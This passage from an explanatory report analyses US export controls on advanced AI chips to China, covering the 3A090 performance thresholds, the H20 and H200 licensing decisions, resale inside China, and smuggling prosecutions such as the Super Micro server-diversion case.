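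The same chip could move in and out of US jurisdiction from one sale to the next, depending on the buyer and on what the seller knew. Suppose a distributor in Taiwan had an A100 to sell in December 2023. The chip met the product test because it was classified under 3A090 and came from a factory full of American equipment. A sale to a company in Shenzhen also met the destination test, so the distributor needed a licence. A sale to an independent Singaporean company did not meet that test, because Singapore was not in the listed groups, and US rules did not apply if the distributor had no reason to expect the chip to go further. If the Singaporean company then shipped the chip to Shenzhen, that reexport needed a licence. If the Singaporean company had a parent in Beijing, the distributor needed a licence to sell to it.

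### Controls on users and controls on chips

An ordinary Entity List listing requires a licence only for items already subject to the EAR, so it does not extend US authority to a TSMC-made chip that is too weak for 3A090 and contains little US content. This helps explain why dealers in China can lawfully sell some of Nvidia's less powerful products to blacklisted universities.

BIS adds footnotes to some organisations' Entity List entries, and some of these footnotes have their own direct product rules. BIS created footnote 1 for Huawei in 2020. In October 2022 it added footnote 4 for 28 organisations connected with supercomputing and AI, including the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. These rules have no performance threshold. They cover any item that meets the technology or factory condition if the seller knows that a footnoted organisation is the purchaser, an intermediary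 or the end user, or that the item will go into something the organisation has ordered. A TSMC-made gaming card for the National University of Defense Technology can therefore need a licence, even though the same card for an unlisted university might not.

The advanced computing rule covers chips based on their performance. According to WireScreen's guide to the rules, the rule's destination test does not depend on a list of entities. A children's hospital in Shanghai and a missile institute in Beijing therefore face the same licence requirement for an H100.

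The two kinds of control have different weaknesses. A blacklisted buyer can have an unlisted firm place its order, and BIS may take months or years to list that firm too. BIS tried to address this in September 2025 with its Affiliates Rule, which was to extend listings to companies at least half-owned by listed ones. Using a new company name does not get around a control on technical features, but a designer can do so by building a chip that stays just below the threshold, as Nvidia has done several times.

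Another BIS direct product rule covers any qualifying item, again without a performance threshold, that the seller knows is for a supercomputer in China or Macau. The EAR define a supercomputer by its total computing power and the space it occupies, so a single server with eight GPUs would not come close to counting as one.

### Why the 2020 purchases probably needed no licence

The 97 AI chips that CSET found in Chinese military contracts from 2020 predate the advanced computing rule. *General Prohibition No. 3*, Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) guidance archived in December 2020, describes the direct product rule of that time. The rule covered foreign-made goods that BIS controlled for national security reasons, certain military and space items, and goods for organisations marked with footnote 1 on the Entity List. It had no specific provision for AI chips. Commercial GPUs were not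 in the national security category, so a Taiwanese-made Nvidia GPU shipped to China was normally outside the EAR.

Some of the other chips may have been subject to the EAR, since Intel, for example, has factories in the United States. But BIS controlled most commercial processors only lightly, and exporters could send them to ordinary Chinese customers without a licence. The seven intermediaries that won the contracts looked like ordinary customers, and none of them was blacklisted.

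The "probably" is needed because BIS did control some of the most capable FPGAs for national security reasons in 2020, and in June of that year it widened its military end-user rule. That rule requires a licence for many lightly controlled goods if the seller knows they are going to a military user in China. A US exporter who took an intermediary for a normal electronics dealer would not have known that the chips were going to a military user. The dealer who signed a contract with a PLA unit did know, and delivering the chip to the unit was an in-country transfer that could have required a licence if the chip was subject to the EAR.

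### The October 2022 test and the chips that passed it

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created category 3A090 and the advanced computing direct product rule. From 21 October 2022, sending a 3A090 chip to China required a licence, whoever the customer was. The direct product rule applied the same requirement to chips made in Taiwan and South Korea. The US government had already imposed a licence requirement for Nvidia's A100 and H100 in a letter to the company that August.

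BIS later described its aim as preventing certain foreign military and intelligence services from developing their own advanced weapons modelling and AI. It expected these services to use AI for military planning and logistics, autonomous systems, radar, signals intelligence and jamming. Restricting every buyer in China suits this aim better than restricting only listed military customers, because most of the PLA's known chip suppliers are civilian firms that are not on any list.

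In the 2022 version, a chip belonged to 3A090 if it exceeded limits on both processing power and communication with other chips.

- For processing power, the designer multiplied the number of operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of each operation. The limit was 4,800. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the values that the chip works on, and multiplying by it puts chips that calculate at different levels of precision on the same scale.
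- For communication, the limit was a total transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second to and from chips other than working memory.

The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and 312 × 16 is 4,992, only 4 percent above the first limit. Its NVLink connections to neighbouring GPUs transfer 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the second limit. These close matches suggest that BIS chose the limits with the A100 in mind.

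Nvidia responded by slowing its chips' connections. The A800 has the same 4,992 score as the A100, but its NVLink connections run at 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 has the H100's processing power in AI calculations, but Nvidia cut its NVLink speed from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. Both chips stayed below the communication limit, so 3A090 did not cover them and Nvidia could sell them in China without a licence.

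The 2022 test included a limit on communication speed because companies train large AI models on thousands of GPUs that constantly exchange results, and slower connections leave the GPUs waiting. Connection speed hardly matters for many smaller jobs. A cyber unit that guesses passwords with hashcat, for instance, can give each GPU its own share of the guesses, so the GPUs exchange almost no data. An A800 is practically as good as an A100 for that job. The test was therefore better suited to slowing China's largest AI developers than to denying useful chips to military units that wanted one server or a few.

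### Total processing performance and performance density

BIS dropped the communication limit a year later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which it released on 17 October 2023, redefined 3A090 using two measures of the processor itself. Total processing performance (TPP) is a tidier version of the 2022 score:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

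MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of multiply-accumulate calculations the chip can perform per second, in trillions. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, and these calculations make up most of a neural network's work. The formula contains a 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the designer uses the one that gives the highest TPP.

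Performance density relates that figure to the size of the chip:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

The applicable area includes only logic dies made with modern three-dimensional transistors, which in practice means processes of about 16 nanometres or less.

Category 3A090 has an upper and a lower band for processors:

- 3A090.a covers a chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92.
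- 3A090.b covers a chip with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

The density measure stops a designer from avoiding the rule by dividing a powerful chip into smaller ones. A quarter of an H100 would have a TPP of about 3,960, well below 4,800, and a buyer could put four of them in a server to recover most of the original performance. But each quarter would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would be the same as the full chip's, about 19, and 3A090.a would still cover it.

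Anyone can repeat these calculations using Nvidia's published specifications. The A100 can perform 156 trillion multiply-accumulate calculations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16, or 4,992. Its die measures 826 square millimetres, which gives a density of 6.0. The H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion per second on 8-bit numbers, for a TPP of 15,832, and its die measures 814 square millimetres. The H20's die is the same size as the H100's, but the chip can perform only 148 trillion, for a TPP of 2,368.

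| Chip | TPP | Performance density | NVLink speed (GB/s) | Under the 2022 test | Under the 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Controlled | 3A090.a |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | Not controlled | 3A090.a |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | Controlled | 3A090.a |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | Not controlled | 3A090.a |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | Not controlled | Not controlled |

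Once connection speed no longer counted, the A800 and H800 had the same legal status as the chips they were based on. The rule took effect on 17 November 2023, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. On 23 October, however, the government told Nvidia that the licence requirement for its most powerful data-centre chips applied immediately. BIS also extended the licence requirement, which had covered China and Macau, to other countries of concern and to companies anywhere that are headquartered in Macau or a Group D:5 country. At the same time, it added two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, thirteen entities in all, to the Entity List under footnote 4. Foundries have since needed a licence to send these companies the chips they order.

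The H20 is just below the new limits. Its TPP is 32 points short of 2,400, the level at which a chip of its density would fall under 3A090.b. Its density of 2.9 is also below the 3.2 limit for chips with a TPP of at least 1,600. A chip with the H20's TPP needs a die of at least 740 square millimetres to stay under 3.2, and Nvidia used one of 814 with much of its processing capacity switched off. The export rule is the obvious explanation for using such an expensive die in a chip of such modest power.

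TPP also does not measure connection or memory bandwidth, which help make the H20 useful. The chip has the full 900-gigabyte connections and more memory bandwidth than the standard H100, and memory bandwidth often limits how fast a trained language model can produce text. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to send the H20 to China, and applied the same requirement to other chips with the H20's memory or connection bandwidth. The letter did not change the thresholds in 3A090. The H200 needs no separate letter because it has the H100's processor and belongs to 3A090.a. However, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case approval of some sales to China.

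### Gaming cards, Samsung's processors and Korean memory

Chips that Nvidia doesn't design or market for data centres are exempt from 3A090 if their TPP is below 4,800, so the Samsung-made GeForce RTX 3080 and 3090 are not covered. The newer RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,285 and needs authorisation for China, but a seller could use a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). Under AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, a copy of a January 2025 rule in an online archive of AI legislation, the exporter had to notify BIS at least 25 days beforehand, supply the chip's TPP, density and memory bandwidth, and say whether it would go into a computing cluster. Data-centre chips in 3A090.b also qualified for the exception, but those in 3A090.a did not.

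The A40 shares the RTX 3090's processor, but Nvidia sells it for data centres. Based on Nvidia's specifications, its TPP is about 2,395 and its density about 3.8, which puts it in 3A090.b. So the same South Korean die can be inside or outside the category, depending on the market Nvidia built the finished product for.

The Samsung-made Orin processor, which the PLA may have wanted for its robot-dog project, is well below the limits. Nvidia advertises the strongest Jetson module at 275 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but that figure includes gains from skipping zeros in the data, which TPP excludes. The module's TPP is about 1,100. No rule based on 3A090 applies to a chip this weak, so BIS can restrict it only based on who the customer is or how the chip will be used.

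3A090 did not cover memory until December 2024, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added 3A090.c for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It covers stacks with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A stack of HBM2, a generation from the late 2010s, transfers 256 gigabytes per second and has an area of about 92 square millimetres, which gives 2.8. All later generations are faster, so the control applies to essentially all HBM that SK Hynix and Samsung make.

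The advanced computing direct product rule covers everything in export control category 3A090, so when high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was added to that category, South Korean production came under US jurisdiction. An HBM stack that Samsung makes with American equipment and sells on its own to a Chinese company now requires a US licence unless an exception applies. HBM already packaged with a processor takes the processor's classification, so the HBM inside an H20 did not by itself mean the H20 needed a licence.

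### The AI Diffusion Rule and what remains of it

By the end of 2024, the rules covered powerful chips bound for China or for Chinese companies abroad, but US jurisdiction still did not cover the shipment of a Taiwanese-made GPU to an independent buyer in Malaysia or Singapore. The Biden administration tried to change this in its last week. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send the most powerful chips to any end user in any country. The bureau argued that exports to any country carried some risk of diversion, and cited public reports of Chinese companies buying controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries the controls did not cover.

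Exceptions softened this requirement for allied countries and small orders. One allowed a buyer chips with a combined TPP of up to 26.9 million a year, or about 1,700 H100s. Separately, BIS rewrote the destination test of the advanced computing direct product rule to cover chips "destined to any location worldwide" instead of only those going to listed countries. As a result, anything that met the product test was now subject to the EAR.

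A test this broad would also affect ordinary manufacturing, where a chip may cross several borders before anyone buys it. BIS therefore created the Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM) licence exception, which allows private companies to receive controlled chips to develop, produce or store them, as long as the final customers are outside Macau and Group D:5. Companies that use it must keep count of the items that enter and leave each facility.

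The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply. On 13 May, the Trump administration's BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, not enforce it in the meantime, and replace it later (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*).

BIS's announcement did not repeal the AI Diffusion Rule, and the text stayed in place for another eighteen months. In 2023 BIS had required a licence for sales to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. The AI Diffusion Rule moved that requirement from one part of the EAR to another, so when BIS stopped enforcing the rule, exporters asked whether the 2023 requirement had lapsed with it. BIS answered in guidance dated 31 May 2026, more than a year after its announcement. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), BIS wrote that the requirement remained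 in force for sales to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or Group D:5. Direct shipments to China had needed a licence throughout, but until the guidance was issued, a seller to a Chinese company's overseas subsidiary could claim that the law was unclear.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule. It also controls chips for foreign data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and gives foundries and packaging companies fewer ways to show that a customer's advanced chip is not in 3A090.a.

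BIS's summary of the rule mentions no exceptions to the repeal, but the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that BIS kept the old rule's ACM exception and worldwide destination test. US jurisdiction therefore still applies worldwide, even though the worldwide licence requirement has gone. For example, a Taiwanese-made H100 being shipped to an independent company in Japan is subject to the EAR, but under the destination rules it normally needs no licence.

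The new controls depend on this jurisdiction because BIS can require a licence for a shipment from Taiwan to Malaysia, or for a GPU in a Japanese data centre that serves Chinese customers, only if the chip is subject to the EAR. Many of those chips would not have been subject to it under the 2023 destination test. The ACM exception also has a practical use, because Malaysia and Singapore, which both have large chip-packaging industries, are on the new licence list.

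The wider test also stops a distributor from arguing that not knowing a 3A090 chip was going to China put the chip outside US law. BIS still has to discover the later sale and, if someone else made that sale, show what the distributor knew. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment on the rule, and BIS may revise it afterwards.

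## Lawful sales and resale inside China

Chinese companies have legally imported large numbers of US-designed AI chips, even since the controls began. Nvidia's revenue from China, including Hong Kong, was $17.1 billion in the year to January 2025, mostly from gaming cards and data-centre chips that needed no licence. Other chips in the country date from before the controls, and in 2026 Nvidia shipped more powerful ones under US licences. Any of these chips can reach a military unit if a civilian owner resells it. The resale may break US law, but it takes place entirely inside China.

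### Old stock and weaker chips

Chinese companies imported A100s, A800s and H800s before the controls covered them. These chips last for years, and companies often replace them while they still work, so used ones keep coming onto the market. US rules cover transfers within China as well as shipments to it, with no general exception for chips that arrived before the controls. A dealer who sells an old A100 today therefore appears to need a US licence, even though the original import was legal. Nobody can legally import more of these chips without a licence, so this supply can only shrink.

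After BIS stopped sales of the A800 and H800, Nvidia offered three more data-centre chips in China: the H20, L20 and L2. The L20 and L2 use the same processors as some of Nvidia's gaming cards. 3A090 does not cover processors with a TPP below 1,600, and the L2's is about 1,540. The L20's TPP is about 1,900, but its die is large enough to keep its performance density just below the limit of 3.2. Both chips lack the fast memory and connections that led the US government to restrict the H20. They are poor for training large models but good for running smaller ones. A language model with 70 billion parameters takes 35 gigabytes if the user compresses each parameter to four bits, so it fits in the 48 gigabytes of memory on one L20.

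Nvidia also adapted its gaming cards for China. The RTX 4090 D has fewer working cores than the 4090, which puts its TPP just below the 4,800 limit for chips not meant for data centres. A military unit can do a lot of password guessing or image sorting with a few of these cards.

Drones and robots need even less computing power. They run on batteries, so their designers look for a chip that draws little electricity, such as the one in a Jetson module. A TPP limit low enough to cover these modules would also cover many ordinary gaming computers. The thresholds therefore have little effect on a military buyer who wants to put a small trained model on a drone.

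### The H20 licence and its reversal

The H20 was the most capable AI chip Nvidia could freely sell in China from early 2024 until April 2025, when the US government began to require a licence. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended that month. The letter imposing the requirement bound only Nvidia, so Chinese dealers with H20s already in stock could probably still sell them to most buyers without breaking US rules.

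In July 2025, Nvidia announced that the US government had promised to grant the licences. A month later, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from sales of such chips in China (The New York Times, 2025).

By then Beijing had become the main obstacle. At the end of July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20. Nvidia denied them, but officials discouraged companies from buying the chip. In November 2025 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that H20 sales in the previous quarter were about $50 million. Most of the H20s in China therefore probably arrived before they began to need a licence in April 2025.

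### The conditions for selling the H200

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China. The H200 has roughly six times the H20's performance, according to Tom's Hardware. Semafor's *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China* described the decision as a compromise between people who opposed all exports of advanced AI chips and people who feared that restrictions would hand the market to Chinese competitors.

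The Bureau of Industry and Security put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026. Until then it had reviewed applications to send such chips to China under a presumption of denial, refusing them unless there was a strong reason to approve. It now considers an application on its merits if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well within both limits. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, only just qualifies, and Nvidia's newer Blackwell data-centre chips do not.

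The exporter also has to meet several conditions:

- **Supply.** The exporter certifies that the sale will not delay any US customer's order or divert foundry capacity from chips for US users.
- **Volume.** The combined TPP of the chips sent to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of the combined TPP of the same product shipped to customers for use in the United States. The count starts when the product first went on sale, so if Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to US customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China.
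- **Customer screening.** The exporter confirms that the chips are not for military or weapons use and that no party to the sale is on the Entity List. It must submit the buyer's procedures for checking its own customers, describe the buyer's physical security, and list any users in China and several other countries who will rent the chips remotely.
- **US testing.** An independent laboratory in the United States confirms the chips' specifications before every shipment. It may test a sample of each batch.

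The new policy applies only to exports from the United States. If Nvidia wanted to ship an H200 straight from Taiwan to Shanghai, BIS would still presumptively deny a license. The chips therefore have to enter the United States first, and the government collects a 25 percent tariff when they do. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the government charges the tariff on import.

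Most of these conditions do little to prevent resale to the military. Laboratory tests can confirm that a chip is no more powerful than its stated specifications, but they can't show who will own it in two years. The volume cap limits how many chips China's whole AI industry can buy, but a PLA unit may want only eight. Customer screening addresses resale, but much of the information comes from the buyer. BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of what exporters certify, using any methods it thinks appropriate.

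### What Nvidia shipped and what Beijing let in

BIS approved about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, according to *U.S. Clears Nvidia H200 Sales to Chinese Tech Giants* from the news aggregator Particle.news. By July 2026 the approved buyers also included the telecommunications company ZTE, according to *US gov't allows Chinese telecom giant ZTE to purchase Nvidia H200* (Ferreira, 2026). ZTE pleaded guilty in 2017 to illegally sending US equipment to Iran.

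Few chips followed at first, because Beijing blocked them. Reuters, as summarised by Particle.news, reported that Chinese customs told agents H200s could not enter the country, and that officials told technology companies to buy them only in special circumstances, such as university research. That exception could also help the defence universities, which are large research institutions.

In February David Peters, who heads export enforcement at the Commerce Department, told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). The licensing policy had begun in January, but a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings noted that sales were still zero in mid-May. Any H200 on the mainland by then had therefore almost certainly arrived outside lawful trade. In July Jeffrey Kessler,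 the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

Beijing relaxed its block in August. ByteDance and Tencent received H200s under import licences that the Chinese government granted case by case (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). James put each company's US allowance at up to 100,000 chips, more than the earlier figure of 75,000, but most had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reported that these chips were to remain in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them.

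In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products to China from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. That was about 2 percent of its reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion. Particle.news valued ten allowances of 75,000 chips each at $15 billion to $20 billion, or about $20,000 to $27,000 per chip. At those prices, $2.4 billion would buy roughly 90,000 to 120,000 H200s.

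EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) gave a much larger estimate of 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong. That many chips would cost at least $12 billion, far more than Nvidia reported. Sales in the previous quarter cannot explain the difference, since they were less than 1 percent of data-centre revenue, according to AiSeek's *US approves New Matrix for H200 chips* (2026). The estimate may include chips that Nvidia had not yet recorded as sold, or it may be too high.

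On 17 November Kress, by then also interim chief executive, said that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported that Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, said only that "national security dynamics" were changing the company's market.

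### The approved company with an empty office

In November 2026 The New York Times investigated New Matrix, a company that the US Commerce Department had reviewed and approved to assemble H200s into AI servers. The article, republished in The Business Times as *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026), reports that the company was 17 months old and that its listed address, in a new industrial park on the north-western edge of Beijing, was an empty shell with wires hanging from the ceiling. The building's directory did not list New Matrix, and a receptionist and a manager at the park's property agency said they had no record of it.

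Chinese corporate records linked New Matrix's owners to a private equity fund the United States blacklisted in 2024. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai fantomcégek jutottak Nvidia AI-chipekhez* (2026), a Hungarian summary of the investigation, identifies the fund as Wise Road. It also describes a second approved company with an empty office, Maginfra, which shares patents and staff with the server maker Inspur. The United States blacklisted Inspur in 2023 for supporting the Chinese military. About two dozen companies had received approval, including Zhejiang Yindun, which has links to military suppliers.

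Two analysts who examined the records told The New York Times that New Matrix might be a front for companies associated with the fund, but the US government has not announced any such finding. The United States blacklisted Wise Road for helping China acquire foreign chip companies, not for supplying the PLA. There is also no public evidence that New Matrix received any chips or passed them to a military user. The criticism of the review itself is stronger, because a visit to the address would have raised obvious questions.

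An assembler is also a riskier recipient than a company that runs chips in its own data centre, because it passes them on to others. Liza Tobin, a former White House adviser on China, expressed concern that chips sent for assembly could end up in prohibited networks. Haste may have made the screening worse. Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that Kessler pressed BIS staff to approve H200 sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

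### How a lawful import becomes an unlawful transfer

Suppose Nvidia sends H200s under licence to an approved assembler, which builds them into servers and sells these to a cloud company named in the licence application. If the licence covers that sale, everything so far is legal. A year later the cloud company sells one server to a dealer, which resells it to a PLA unit. Both later sales are in-country transfers that need a US licence. Under the January rule, BIS still reviews in-country transfers with a presumption of denial, even when the new owner is a civilian company.

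The dealer is unlikely to apply for a licence. When a chip is exported from the United States, a US officer can compare the customs declaration with the licence, but a sale inside China leaves only an invoice, held by two Chinese companies that have no duty under Chinese law to show it to BIS. US officials can visit the original buyer's data centre only with Beijing's cooperation, and by then the server may be gone.

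It is also difficult to hold anyone responsible. Nvidia would break the rules if it sold to the assembler knowing that the chips would go to the PLA, but it may have had no reason to suspect this. The dealer did know, but a small Chinese company with no property or staff in the United States has little to fear from an American court.

Resale can be profitable too. EconoTimes reported that by late October 2026, a quote on the mainland for a server with eight H200s was roughly three times its level a year earlier. The rise suggests that licensed imports had not met demand, although a quote doesn't show that a server sold at that price. Even a small leak from a single allowance of 75,000 chips would matter. If one chip in a thousand were diverted, that would be 75 chips, more than the 56 restricted ones that C4ADS found in university contracts over six and a half months.

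Transferring weaker chips, such as a Taiwanese-made L20 or gaming card, may be legal because these chips are often outside the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

### Military end-user lists and the Affiliates Rule

The military end-user rule, which BIS widened in 2020, applies to any organisation that meets its definition of a military end user, whether or not BIS has named it. The definition includes the armed services, the national police, intelligence bodies and any organisation whose work is intended to support military uses. The rule covers only specified goods, but a separate rule for military-intelligence users covers every item subject to the EAR.

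To help sellers, BIS published a Military End-User List in December 2020, initially naming 58 Chinese and 45 Russian organisations. It warned that the list was incomplete and that sellers had to check other customers themselves, but looking up a name is far easier than investigating what an unlisted company does. Both military rules also depend on the seller's knowledge and on the item being subject to the EAR. They therefore do not cover sales by a distributor who honestly believes its customer is civilian, or most foreign-made chips below the 3A090 thresholds. The Pentagon's separate list of Chinese military companies mainly restricts those companies' business with the US Defense Department and does not by itself require a licence for chip sales.

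Blacklisting buyers one at a time is slow, because BIS has to identify each company, gather evidence and get other government departments to agree. A blacklisted company may be able to keep buying through a newly registered firm, or through a subsidiary it already has under a different name.

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the Affiliates Rule in September 2025 to deal with subsidiaries. The bureau's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) explains that any company at least 50 percent owned by one or more organisations on the Entity List would automatically face the same restrictions. The rule adds up the shares of different listed owners, so a company owned 30 percent by one and 25 percent by another would qualify. It also follows ownership down a chain. If a listed defence group owned 60 percent of a holding company that owned half of a server maker, the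 restrictions would apply to the server maker too. The rule treats companies owned by those on the Military End-User List in the same way.

The Affiliates Rule would add less than it seems to for the most powerful chips, because every buyer in China already needs a licence. But the January rule bars Entity List organisations from taking part in an H200 sale, and the Affiliates Rule would extend that bar to their majority-owned subsidiaries without BIS having to find and name each one. It would also matter for gaming cards and other weaker chips if the parent company's Entity List entry had one of the footnotes that cover foreign-made goods.

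The rule would not have settled the New Matrix case, because the reports describe ties between its owners and a blacklisted fund but do not show that the fund owns half of the company. Shared patents and staff, as at Maginfra, do not count as ownership. The rule would also not cover the independent resellers that supply many military units and universities, because a reseller can work mainly for blacklisted customers even if none of them owns a share in it.

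The Affiliates Rule was in force for only about six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it on 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China, and it was due to return automatically a year later, in November 2026. Days before that deadline, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. At the same time, China extended its suspension of export controls on 16 US organisations by two months, to carry out what the two governments had agreed in trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The rule remains suspended as of December 2026, and its return depends at least partly on those talks.

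### The arguments over licensed sales

Supporters of licensed sales argue that a ban helps Chinese chip makers, because Chinese AI companies that can't buy from Nvidia will buy Huawei's chips and write their software for them, giving Huawei revenue it can use to improve. Brookings argues that US companies still have an advantage in the world's AI and chip markets, and that policymakers should not put it at risk by trying to hold China back technologically. Semafor reported that some White House officials believed the existing restrictions had more or less failed. A licensed sale also leaves records of the buyer, the quantity and the intended users, which a smuggler would try to conceal.

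Opponents reply that the H200 gives Chinese companies a chip suited to training large models, which they could not legally buy before. Albergotti (2025) reported in Semafor that executives at leading US AI companies expected it to strengthen competitors such as Alibaba in other countries. A separate objection is that military buyers can also get chips sold to civilian companies, through resale or shared projects. McFaul and Bresnick's evidence of PLA interest in US-designed hardware supports this objection.

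The events of 2026 weaken the claim that sales keep China dependent on US technology. Beijing blocked the H20, delayed the H200 and then let in limited numbers of them, which suggests that it will protect its own chip makers whatever Washington allows. Beijing's restrictions also reduced the possible harm from licensed sales, since Nvidia shipped far fewer H200s than the United States had authorised.

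Licensing probably matters more to China's large AI developers than to military buyers, whose recorded orders are mostly small. A company that wants 50,000 H200s has few other ways to get them, so a US refusal would be a serious obstacle. A PLA unit that wants eight chips can look for old stock, accept weaker chips or buy smuggled ones from a dealer. Licensed sales give such dealers another source of supply, but university buyers were finding H200s in China before the first licensed shipment arrived.

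## Smuggling through third countries

US prosecutors have begun to describe how restricted chips reach China without a licence. By mid-November 2026, the Trump administration had charged seventeen people in six investigations into the alleged smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars, according to the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed* (2026).

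Most cases follow a similar pattern. A company outside China orders servers that contain restricted GPUs and declares that it will use them itself or supply a local customer. The server maker or distributor accepts the declaration and ships them to a country such as Malaysia or Singapore. A freight company there sends them on to Hong Kong or mainland China, often in new packaging. Until November 2026, a sale to an independent company in Malaysia or Singapore normally needed no licence, so no US official examined the buyer beforehand. The seller had to check the buyer, mostly from documents the buyer had written.

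### The Super Micro case

The largest prosecution began in March 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* sets out the charges against Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of a US server maker, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The announcement does not name the server maker, but the Associated Press identified it as Super Micro, whose servers several Chinese defence universities have bought. Super Micro is not a defendant. It said in March that it was cooperating with the investigation and that the men's alleged actions broke its policies.

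According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia placed the orders and claimed to be the end user. Many of the servers were assembled in the United States and went first to the manufacturer's facilities in Taiwan, then to the buyer. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. The defendants and the buyer's executives allegedly discussed quantities and Chinese delivery addresses with brokers on encrypted messaging apps.

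Prosecutors say the manufacturer's compliance team, whose job was to prevent this, received false records from the buyer and from the defendants, two of whom were senior colleagues. In August 2025 the manufacturer audited a warehouse where the buyer was supposedly keeping its purchases. The defendants had allegedly filled it with "dummy" servers, non-working replicas of machines that had already gone to China. They staged thousands of these replicas during the scheme.

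They later reused some of the replicas for an inspection by the US Commerce Department. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing the warehouse. They used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, which they moved onto the replicas and boxes. An inspector who compares serial numbers with an invoice can miss this substitution because the replicas carry the correct numbers.

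The Southeast Asian company bought $2.5 billion worth of servers from the manufacturer in 2024 and 2025, and news reports often give that figure as the amount smuggled. The announcement says that "massive quantities" of these servers went to China but gives a value for only one period, late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth of US-assembled servers allegedly reached China. If the indictment is accurate, the total diverted is therefore between $510 million and $2.5 billion.

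Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, as AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reported. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial. Chang, a Taiwanese citizen, is a fugitive.

### Other US prosecutions

In August 2025 prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two Chinese nationals who ran ALX Solutions, a small California company. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party describes at least 21 shipments through Singapore and Malaysia, containing restricted chips worth tens of millions of dollars. Companies in Hong Kong and mainland China made the payments, rather than the stated end users. The alleged exports began in October 2022, the month the controls took effect. ALX is accused of hiding the chips' destination, and because it was also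 the exporter, no other company was in a position to question where they were going.

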